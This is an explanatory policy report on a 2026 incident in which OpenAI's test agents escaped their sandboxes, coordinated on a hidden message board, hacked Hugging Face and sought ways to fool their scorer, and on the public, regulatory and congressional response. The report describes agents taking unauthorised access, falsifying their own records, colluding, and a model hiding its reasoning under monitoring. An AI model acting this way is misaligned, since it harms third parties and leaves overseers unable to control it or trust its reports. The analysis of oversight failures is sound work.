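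The agents tried to break out because they were misaligned, and poor containment let them succeed. A better sandbox would probably have protected Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI would still have had models that tend to break the rules when a task goes wrong, and it would have had less reason to notice the problem.

### Does the absence of malice matter?

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In his August article, Lieu made a similar point about the model, which he wrote "was just trying to finish its homework", but he argued that this should scare readers more, not less.

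Lieu is right that the absence of malice offers little protection. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials regardless of the agents' motives, and a safety check that looked only for hostile intentions would have missed these agents. Lieu's claim that advanced models "will stop at nothing" goes too far, since some agents refused to take part and others ruled out particular tactics, though too few did so to stop the attack.

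Lieu also asks what would happen if someone gave a model bad intent. That would be deliberate misuse rather than a model going rogue, but the incident is still relevant. The agents reached private source code and production credentials while looking for help with a test. People who directed similar agents at the same systems could use that access to do far more damage.

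## What did OpenAI make public, and when?

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but most of what is now known came out in August. The admission has held up, though much of the rest of OpenAI's initial account has changed. The incident began earlier and spread further than OpenAI first described, and some of its staff had noticed parts of it at the time.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, before any of these corrections.

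### The first accounts, 16–21 July

Hugging Face was the first to publish, in a notice on 16 July. It reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion over a weekend, but it did not know which model had powered the agents. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. In both cases the attacker would have been using someone else's model, so readers had little reason to suspect a leading developer's own test. Hugging Face knew that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers.

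OpenAI's post five days later identified the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which it said had been looking for solutions to ExploitGym. The models had reached the internet through a zero-day in an internal package service that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI called these findings preliminary. It did not say when the attack happened, how many agents were involved, or how the two models had worked together.

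OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over the package server before the outage of early July, but its post also left this out and described the test environment as "highly isolated". OpenAI had linked its models to the Hugging Face attack only the day before, so it may not yet have worked out how the attack was related to the earlier breach. Still, a reader would have come away thinking that the isolation had failed only once.

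OpenAI's post also said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true but incomplete. The alert concerned only OpenAI's own network, and the company needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the activity to the attack on Hugging Face.

Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. His criticism was reasonable, because OpenAI's headline presented itself and Hugging Face as partners addressing an incident, and the post encouraged other defenders to apply for access to OpenAI's cyber-capable models. But OpenAI was quick to accept responsibility, doing so within about a day of finding the evidence.

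### The other sandbox escapes

OpenAI published a separate post earlier the same week. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the post concerned the same unreleased model, which had also escaped from its sandboxes during other tests. The model did not break into any other company's systems in those cases, and OpenAI did not say when the escapes happened.

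The 21 July post about Hugging Face apparently refers to this earlier post when it mentions a blog on safety "in an era of long horizon models", meaning models that work on a task for a long time. But it mentions the blog only to explain which safeguards had been switched off during ExploitGym. People who read only the 21 July post would not have learned that the model had escaped its sandbox on other occasions.

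This was the best public evidence in July that the escape was part of a pattern, and it was easy to miss. Willison (2026) listed three documents available on 22 July to explain the attack: the ExploitGym paper, Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's post of 21 July.

### Demands for detail and the late-July corrections

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July, saying that the company was still investigating. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that by the next day several prominent people in AI were asking for more information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted "far more details" about the case and wanted to know how AI companies use their models internally, beyond the tests they run before a release. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder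 who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript. He wondered whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking or whether its goals had drifted as it handed work to other agents.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. Five days later he was at OpenAI as one of the outside investigators.

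OpenAI replied on 24 July that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report when it finished, but it gave no date. On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he had asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

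OpenAI first added substantial information on 28 July, when it updated its original post. It now described the "pre-release model" as an internal-only research prototype that it had never intended to release. This made Toner's request more pressing, because a rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered this one.

The number of outsiders known to be affected also grew. OpenAI had found that its models used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It also mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations", without saying whose they were or when they were accessed. It stressed that it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, where the models had compromised the platform itself.

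OpenAI also said the package service was Artifactory and acknowledged that its models had found further flaws in it. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, listed eight vulnerabilities in its release notes.

OpenAI wrote in the update that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype. The next day, it found another saved version from the same model family still running, which it disclosed in August. The statement may have been accurate for the one model it described, but readers could easily have thought that the whole family was offline.

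On 29 July OpenAI announced that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to validate its findings and that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour.

Hugging Face also had to correct its account. It published its technical reconstruction on 27 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it then revised the stated length of the campaign and its description of the datasets, and on 30 July it clarified that an unknown third party had run the application that the agents used as a base and had labelled it CyberGym. ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved. Some of the changes in the public story therefore came from two companies investigating a complicated attack, and do not suggest that anyone was hiding anything.

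### The Black Hat talk

The story changed most on 5 August, when Eric Wallace, who works on alignment at OpenAI, and Michael Dalton, a security engineer there, spoke at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Their session was a late addition to the programme. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, described it as the first time OpenAI executives had spoken out about how the hack happened.

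The speakers revealed the message board, which agents had used to coordinate attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure as well as on Hugging Face, according to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). They also said the agents had been working together for months and had compromised the package server before the outage of early July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

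The talk made clear that OpenAI had already had one serious breach and had restarted the tests. Until then, the incident could be seen as a surprise in which unusually capable models found an unknown flaw and got out before anyone could react. The fuller account is much more embarrassing for OpenAI, and the company deserves some credit for giving it publicly three weeks before its report was ready.

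### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI's technical report was 37 pages long, and the outside investigators' report was 91. The most damaging new information was that OpenAI's staff had seen some of the activity and let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* led with this. OpenAI said its staff first saw the activity in late May and decided on 27 June to let a suspicious test continue.

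The report also revealed earlier traces. According to a table at the end, agents wrote the first known stray file to the package server on 20 April. On 13 May, an agent with permitted web access used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file. Neither event led directly to the July attack, but both involved behaviour that became central to it.

OpenAI published two versions of its main admission that day. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post says they "should have". Only the second wording accepts fault. The post is franker in other ways too. In it, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", conceded that it "should never have occurred" and attributed it partly to weaknesses in how the company had escalated early warnings.

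Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI had still not published the prompt containing the agents' initial instructions and did not respond to her question about it. She also wrote that OpenAI's technical report contained no code and none of the real messages its staff had shown at Black Hat, whereas Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its own systems. Her complaint about the messages is only partly fair, because the companion post quotes several.

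The prompt is the more important omission. With its exact wording, outsiders could judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents to stay within bounds. Without it, readers have to rely on the summary by Wijk and colleagues, which suggests that the instructions were fairly clear.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI set the limits of the METR and Redwood investigation, which Wijk and colleagues describe openly. On 29 July they agreed to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.

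The investigators were also not asked to judge whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the first message boards in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. Almost all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI explained that a model first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. These dates make sense for studying the attack, but are a poor choice for finding out whether OpenAI could have prevented it.

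The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the end of their two-day first visit. They told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions from these and asked for much broader data. OpenAI at first preferred to proceed with what they had, saying that assembling the rest would take substantial time. It then checked and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and it invited the team back for a third visit with about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. The final collection covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

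The investigators learned only on their third visit, from the extra data, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. The report would have missed this finding, one of its most worrying, if OpenAI had held them to the original two days.

OpenAI also used its right to redact. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It cited intellectual property for both decisions. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

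They also could not question the main model. OpenAI told them it had shut the model down, so its own researchers could not use it either. The shutdown was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented outsiders from testing how the model would behave in a slightly different situation.

The investigators were unpaid, but they received about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This pressure was subtler but may matter more, and they acknowledge that it affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for setting "an excellent precedent".

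A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was also posted, criticized OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and for then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require it after serious incidents. A crash investigator doesn't need the airline's permission to ask about maintenance, whereas METR and Redwood could look only at what OpenAI agreed to show them.

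### New allegations in September

The New York Times reported on these limits on 3 September. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman six days later that, according to the Times, OpenAI had dictated the terms, provided data on only one week and restricted other access. This largely matches what Wijk and colleagues had already disclosed. The formal period was 18 days, but in practice they worked with about a week of records.

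In his letter, Blumenthal also raised a possible gap in OpenAI's account. Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made over several weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the posts by June and had cut off access. In July OpenAI had acknowledged that its models used public web tools, including sites for sharing text, but had not described anything like this.

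The evidence is weaker than for the main incident because it depends partly on what the agents wrote about themselves. But it is plausible, because it fits what OpenAI researchers had told Wijk and colleagues about earlier unauthorised message boards. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's August report covered the attack on Hugging Face in detail, but if the German posts are genuine, it gave an incomplete picture of how often the company's agents had been escaping.

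### What was known on 23 July and by mid-September

The left column below draws on Hugging Face's notice and the two posts OpenAI published in the week of 21 July. The right column adds both companies' later disclosures, the findings of Wijk and colleagues, and the allegations in Blumenthal's letter.

| What a legislator could have known on 23 July | What was known by mid-September |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Neither company had published exact dates. | The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents had been misusing OpenAI's package server since the spring. |
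| The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. | An internal-only research model, never meant for release, did most of it. A third model attacked OpenAI's own systems. |
| The models had acted in some unexplained "combination". | About 1,200 agents shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. |
| The models wanted the answers to their test. | Many agents could already produce the answers. Their main aim was to learn how to fool the scorer. |
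| Hugging Face was the only outside victim that OpenAI had named. | Agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Outside researchers reported thousands of posts on a German website. |
| Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected customers. | Agents had run code on 41 production servers, opened five customer datasets and copied four private code repositories. |
| The unreleased model had left its sandbox in other tests, on unknown dates. | Agents had gained unauthorised internet access by 26 May and taken over the package server in June. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. |
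| OpenAI's security team had found the suspicious activity itself. | OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and June without stopping the tests. OpenAI learned of its role a week after the attack ended. |

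## How did the White House, agencies and Congress respond to the incident?

The White House monitored the incident, and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance three months later. No federal agency appears to have taken public action against OpenAI. Members of Congress sent the company at least five letters demanding information. OpenAI answered one of them on 31 August, mostly by pointing to material already public. The most forceful response came from Alabama's attorney general, who issued a subpoena.

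### The White House

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure by 23 July and was monitoring the situation, according to a White House official cited in Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was in Washington the next week and expected to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, and lawmakers from both parties.

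The administration had acted much more forcefully in June. Five Democratic senators described those events in a letter of 3 August (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in response to what the senators called a narrow jailbreak finding, meaning that someone had found a way around some of the models' safeguards. On 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. No comparable restriction appears to have followed the attack on Hugging Face, although a real break-in is more serious than a narrow jailbreak.

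This has some fairly ordinary explanations. Export controls govern which foreigners may use a model, and only a few OpenAI staff used the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had also blocked the test before telling the public about the attack.

Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly called the incident a "dramatic example" of AI's risks and wrote that the government "cannot be passive". But most of their letter is about clumsy intervention. They argued that abrupt, unexplained restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, citing Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model when American ones refused to help analyse the attack.

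The senators gave the administration 30 days to answer nine questions, including which agencies decide on restrictions, what legal powers they rely on and how a company can appeal. An executive order already provided for voluntary review of powerful models before release. The senators wanted Congress to put a process into law.

### Federal agencies

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. As a result, the FBI heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed it, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an investigation, but one may be under way, since both usually keep investigations confidential. A prosecution would be difficult because federal hacking law mostly targets people who break into computers intentionally,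 and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

CISA, which would run the scheme in the Lieu–Moran bill, does not appear to have commented publicly on the incident. Chris Krebs, who led the agency in Trump's first term, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that organisations should know whether they could spot an AI operating inside their network and shut it down fast.

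The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department. In 2026 it assessed several Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse the attack. But NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, lists nothing from that summer that is recognisably about the incident.

The centre also had trouble keeping a director. CyberScoop reported that Chris Fall stepped down months after taking over and that NIST's director filled in. An earlier head, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days in April. On 13 August, the California Democrat Ro Khanna (2026) asked the commerce secretary about the lack of permanent leadership. These leadership problems could help explain why the centre was so quiet, but there is no direct evidence of this.

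### The October guidance

In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency that also helps protect government networks, published the first substantial federal document on this kind of incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for what most people call advanced AI, and the Commerce Department had renamed its testing centre to match.

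The guidance introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise limits set by their operator. Such an incident can occur during development, testing or ordinary use, even if no outsider is affected. Under this definition, OpenAI had a control incident by June, when agents took over its package server, and arguably in May, when they first reached the internet without permission. The agencies also want companies to prepare for near-misses. The failed attack on the package server on 8 May would probably have been one.

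Several of the practices correspond closely to what went wrong at OpenAI. The agencies advise companies to let agents communicate with each other only through the intended channels, to route any necessary internet access through a monitored gateway, and to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws. They also advise checking and strengthening containment before restarting agents. OpenAI rebuilt its server before resuming testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

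NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 20 October without naming OpenAI or Hugging Face. The guidance focuses on training and testing, so the incident probably influenced it, but the underlying work had started earlier. The administration had asked for work on AI incidents in its 2025 AI Action Plan, and more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject on 14 May, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

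Notifying the government is one of the ten practices in the guidance, all of which are voluntary.

### The states and other countries

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of 15 state attorneys general, all Republicans (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They told OpenAI to keep its records, protect whistleblowers and stop all testing of the kind that led to the attack until it could show that it could run such tests safely.

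The attorneys general argued that OpenAI had been on notice, citing a Reuters report that an agent had left notes explaining how other agents could escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. OpenAI's August disclosures about the message board made the claim about the notes much more credible. Casar later complained that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied the claim about the monitoring systems.

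The letter's demand that OpenAI stop testing has a drawback, because a company that never tests its models' ability to carry out attacks will not know how dangerous they are. The letter leaves OpenAI a way to resume testing, but it does not describe what proof of safety would be enough.

On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced an investigation into whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. The office asked for the names of everyone involved in the intrusion or the tests behind it, and of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. It also asked for documents on the damage and on any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models.

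A subpoena is a legal order, so it carries more force than a letter from a member of Congress. But consumer protection law doesn't fit this case well, because the direct victim was another company and OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the damage. The state might have a better case if it found that OpenAI had misled customers about its safety practices.

California's attorney general did not sign the states' letter, although OpenAI is based in San Francisco. It is unclear whether California acted separately, or whether the European Union, France or the UK took action against the company.

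On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed a similar problem in its own cybersecurity tests. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. The agents did not need either action to finish their task. Casar noted the disclosure in a letter the following week.

Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, issued an advisory that drew on both companies' accounts of the incident. It recommended practical defences for organisations that might be attacked, such as separating internal clusters so that credentials stolen from one machine give access to fewer systems. This advice would have been useful to Hugging Face, where the agents moved between clusters within hours.

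### Congress's first requests

Before OpenAI disclosed the incident, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed compulsory NSA testing of the most powerful models. Afterwards he spoke to OpenAI employees and said the case showed why government agencies needed to be involved in testing and have "visibility throughout the process", according to Reuters.

The last part of that demand matters most, because officials would have needed access to OpenAI's internal research to learn about the main model.

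Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, and Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, sent OpenAI the first formal request on 31 July. They lead the cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee, which also has the Lieu–Moran bill. In a letter released by the committee (2026), they asked Altman for a briefing on how the models had got past OpenAI's controls and why the company had apparently failed to notice in real time. They set no date, but *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) says they wanted the briefing as soon as possible.

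Ogles and Ramirez also wrote that safeguards against misuse of AI models can be overcome and can stop defenders from using the models to investigate an attack, a problem most other critics did not mention. The first point hardly applies to this case, because OpenAI had switched off the relevant filters for its test, but the second describes what happened to Hugging Face. Ogles and Ramirez wanted to work with industry to understand these limits better. Their letter was the mildest sent to OpenAI and the only one from members of both parties.

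On the same day, dozens of advocacy groups and some academics asked Congress for much more in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). They called for an immediate congressional investigation and binding standards on how companies test powerful models. They argued that OpenAI had chosen the model, the test and the safeguards, while other people had borne the risk.

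### Casar's 23 questions

On 10 August, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Doris Matsui of California sent OpenAI the most detailed set of questions it had received by then. Their letter was also signed by 27 other House Democrats, including Ramirez. Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026) lists them all. They asked OpenAI to release its logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August, and wanted Congress to hold hearings and investigate whether OpenAI was culpable.

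Many of the group's questions were about the basic chronology, which OpenAI had not yet published. Looking beyond the incident, the group also asked how often in the past year OpenAI's internal models had acted outside their permitted limits, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. It also asked whether models had left anything behind that could weaken OpenAI's control over later models.

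One question concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Casar and the others wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI released a model it rated as high risk for cyberattacks. OpenAI did not add certain safeguards against misalignment that the framework prescribed, because it judged that the model could not act on its own for long periods. But it acknowledged that month that it lacked robust tests for this ability. The July agents worked for days without human direction. They ran on different models, so this does not show that OpenAI was wrong about the earlier one, but it makes OpenAI's reasoning look risky.

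OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. According to Casar's follow-up of 2 September, the company referred him to its Black Hat talk, its August post, the METR and Redwood investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog. He called this insufficient and gave OpenAI until 15 September to answer in full.

OpenAI could reasonably answer some of the questions by pointing to published reports, since by then it had given a detailed timeline and explained which model did what. But the reports could not replace the logs, and Casar listed several questions they left open. OpenAI had not counted the times its models had reached the internet without permission. It had not said how it classified the models under its own framework, or what had happened to the credentials and data the models took. Its reply also did not name any law enforcement or government agency it had shared information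 with.

Two of Casar's points were weaker. He wrote that OpenAI had let its tests continue after warnings on both 27 June and 5 July, but after the second warning it took the package server offline and rebuilt it before the tests resumed. He also wanted a commitment to safeguards that would guarantee no recurrence, which no developer could honestly promise for agents that find unknown flaws in software.

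### The September inquiries

The August reports led to two more demands from the Senate. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on 9 September with seven questions and a deadline of 24 September. He asked for a list of every case in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. He also asked when the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI had said was overseeing its review, first heard about the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

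Blumenthal also raised concerns about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched six days earlier. He said OpenAI had disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and had shown signs of hiding its thinking when it knew it was being watched. Safety researchers had also warned that changes to its design could make incidents like the July attack harder to investigate. Wijk and colleagues had worked out the agents' motives mainly by reading their written reasoning, so investigators would have less to read if a model did more of its reasoning without writing it down. Blumenthal used this point to argue for his bill, which would require independent audits.

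Josh Hawley opened his inquiry the same week, as chair of the Senate's disaster management subcommittee. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents, including internal communications about its leaders' decisions, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Hawley called it "reckless" to continue testing after staff learned what the agents were doing. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report and given the outside investigators too little access.

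OpenAI did not respond to Axios when the story broke. A spokesperson later told CyberScoop that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The spokesperson described the incident as a warning about increasingly capable AI "across the industry".

Hawley had more power to pursue his inquiry than the Democrats did because he chaired a subcommittee and could at least call hearings, as could Ogles. Casar and Blumenthal, as members of the minority party, could not schedule hearings or issue subpoenas on their own, so they depended on OpenAI's cooperation and on publicity. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the September and October deadlines, whether Ogles and Ramirez received their briefing, or whether any committee has held a hearing on the incident or published findings.

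### A careless company or a dangerous technology?

The officials agreed that something had gone badly wrong but disagreed about what it was. Ogles and Ramirez treated the incident mainly as a security failure at OpenAI, and most of the state attorneys general's letter described it that way too. Iowa's Brenna Bird, who led the group, blamed both the company and the AI in one statement, saying that OpenAI "badly managed a security test" and then that "the AI weaponized itself" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

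Casar and Blumenthal saw OpenAI's secrecy as a large part of the problem. Their complaint became stronger as OpenAI kept disclosing events that it had left out of its first account. This complaint is also the hardest to resolve with better engineering, because a company that repairs its sandbox can still decide what outsiders see.

Hawley went furthest in treating the incident as a sign of a general danger from AI. He connected it with warnings from AI researchers, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had just estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hawley also asked what would happen if agents broke into banks or utilities. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) likewise presented the two senators' letters as evidence of growing worry in Washington that AI could escape human control.

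More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter on 28 July asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, Axios reported. Sam Altman said the same day that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". In August OpenAI announced it would slow development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Reuters.

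This broader framing is partly convenient for OpenAI because it presents one company's mistakes as everyone's problem. The evidence for a security failure is much more direct, since OpenAI kept testing after its staff noticed a problem. Hubinger's estimate is a judgement about future AI systems, so nothing that happened at Hugging Face could confirm it.

Poor security at OpenAI is only part of the explanation. The British institute also saw GPT-5.6 Sol agents act outside their limits in its own tests. Casar wrote that Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had reported a similar problem: partly because of a misconfiguration, models reached the internet after being told they had no access. All of these cases involved OpenAI's models, so they are stronger evidence about how OpenAI trains its models than about AI in general.

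The remedy depends on what one thinks went wrong. Better-secured test environments would address most of the concerns Ogles and Ramirez raised, while Blumenthal wanted mandatory audits. Lieu and Moran focused on the power to shut a model down. Casar came closest to testing that idea by asking OpenAI, in an August letter, at what point it could have stopped the incident and what it would have needed in order to do so.

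## How did Lieu and Moran cite the incident, and did it prompt their bill?

Lieu and Moran used the attack on Hugging Face to argue for their bill from the day they introduced it, but they had a draft before the attack became public. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The news may have influenced when they introduced the bill, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

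### The sponsors' statements

In a press release on 23 July, Rep. Ted Lieu's office called the danger of advanced AI models "no longer theoretical" and cited two incidents as proof. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had gone rogue, escaped its sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face. Six weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used an export law against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. According to the release, the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

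Neither sponsor's own quotation in the release mentions OpenAI or Hugging Face. Lieu described a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that acts, for example by moving money or running transport systems. Moran said that AI would keep advancing "and it should", that stewardship meant ensuring that humans can still control what they build, and that the issue needed "achievable policy".

Lieu did link the bill to the attack elsewhere that day. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico report on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's site, reported that he had pointed to OpenAI's disclosure and to recent White House clampdowns on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Moran does not appear to have cited the attack in his own words. He may have preferred a calmer argument because the Trump administration, which his party supports, had warned that heavy AI rules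 could make American companies less competitive.

Lieu's tone became more urgent in August. On the 6th, the day after OpenAI's Black Hat talk, he told CNBC that the bill had to pass that year because closed-weight models, whose makers keep the underlying files private, were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies. CNBC's report, posted on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's site as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), noted that Anthropic's and Meta's models had since hacked other companies too, during cybersecurity tests.

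In the same interview, Lieu compared the bill to crash testing for cars. He said it would not slow model development and would matter only "after you complete your model" and find a serious flaw. That description doesn't fit the incident he was citing, in which an unreleased prototype did most of the damage during a test.

Lieu made his fullest argument in an opinion article on 14 August, *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), which drew three lessons from the attack. First, advanced models are relentless in completing a task. Second, a sandbox built to contain a model failed, and adequate guardrails will become harder to build as models get smarter. Third, the model acted without malice, so a model that someone had given bad intentions could be worse.

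To illustrate the first lesson, Lieu imagined sending his son to buy milk with $4 when the price had risen to $5. His son would come home without milk, but an agent fixed on its goal might rob a bank. The agent with the spreadsheet task in May behaved much like this. Lieu also described a real case from April, when an agent deleted a software company's entire production database while trying to fix a credential problem. When he had an agent pitch an article to the Los Angeles Times, he gave it a new email account because he could not predict what it would do with his real one.

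The lessons explain why agents are dangerous, but they only partly support this bill. If the sandbox failed, the obvious remedy is a better sandbox, but the bill sets no standards for test environments. Lieu presented the kill switch as a last resort and compared it to the safety cut-offs on subways and jet skis, and to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. Those comparisons work best for a product already released to the public. They would apply to the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but hardly to a model that only a few OpenAI staff could use.

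### The Commerce Department's June directive

The sponsors' second example began when researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify security flaws and show how to exploit them, according to Anthropic's account in Roll Call. On 12 June, after the government learned of the finding, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* in Tom's Hardware.

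Lieu complained that Washington had to use "a blunt trade instrument" with no defined risk thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. This complaint is a stronger argument for the bill than the attack on Hugging Face, because it concerns released models and a government that wanted to act quickly. The bill offers measures ranging from slowing a model down to switching it off.

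The sponsors overstated the government's role in their July release when they said that Commerce used the law "to shut down those systems". The order applied only to foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by suspending the models more widely. Lieu was more careful in August, when he wrote that the directive "resulted in" the models going offline. Anthropic could already switch its models off, so the episode supports giving the government a clear legal power more than making companies build the switch.

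The bill might not have helped in June anyway. DHS could issue an order only after a covered incident, such as sabotage of a shutdown, serious unintended harm, concealment from a monitoring system or a loss of control. Researchers finding a way around a model's safeguards does not clearly fit any of these. Unless someone had used the method to cause serious harm, Commerce would probably have had to improvise again, and the draft would not have stopped it from using export controls.

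The directive also had consequences abroad. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch" over technology that other countries depend on, according to Politico. The sponsors used the same term in their bill's title.

### How accurate were the sponsors' claims?

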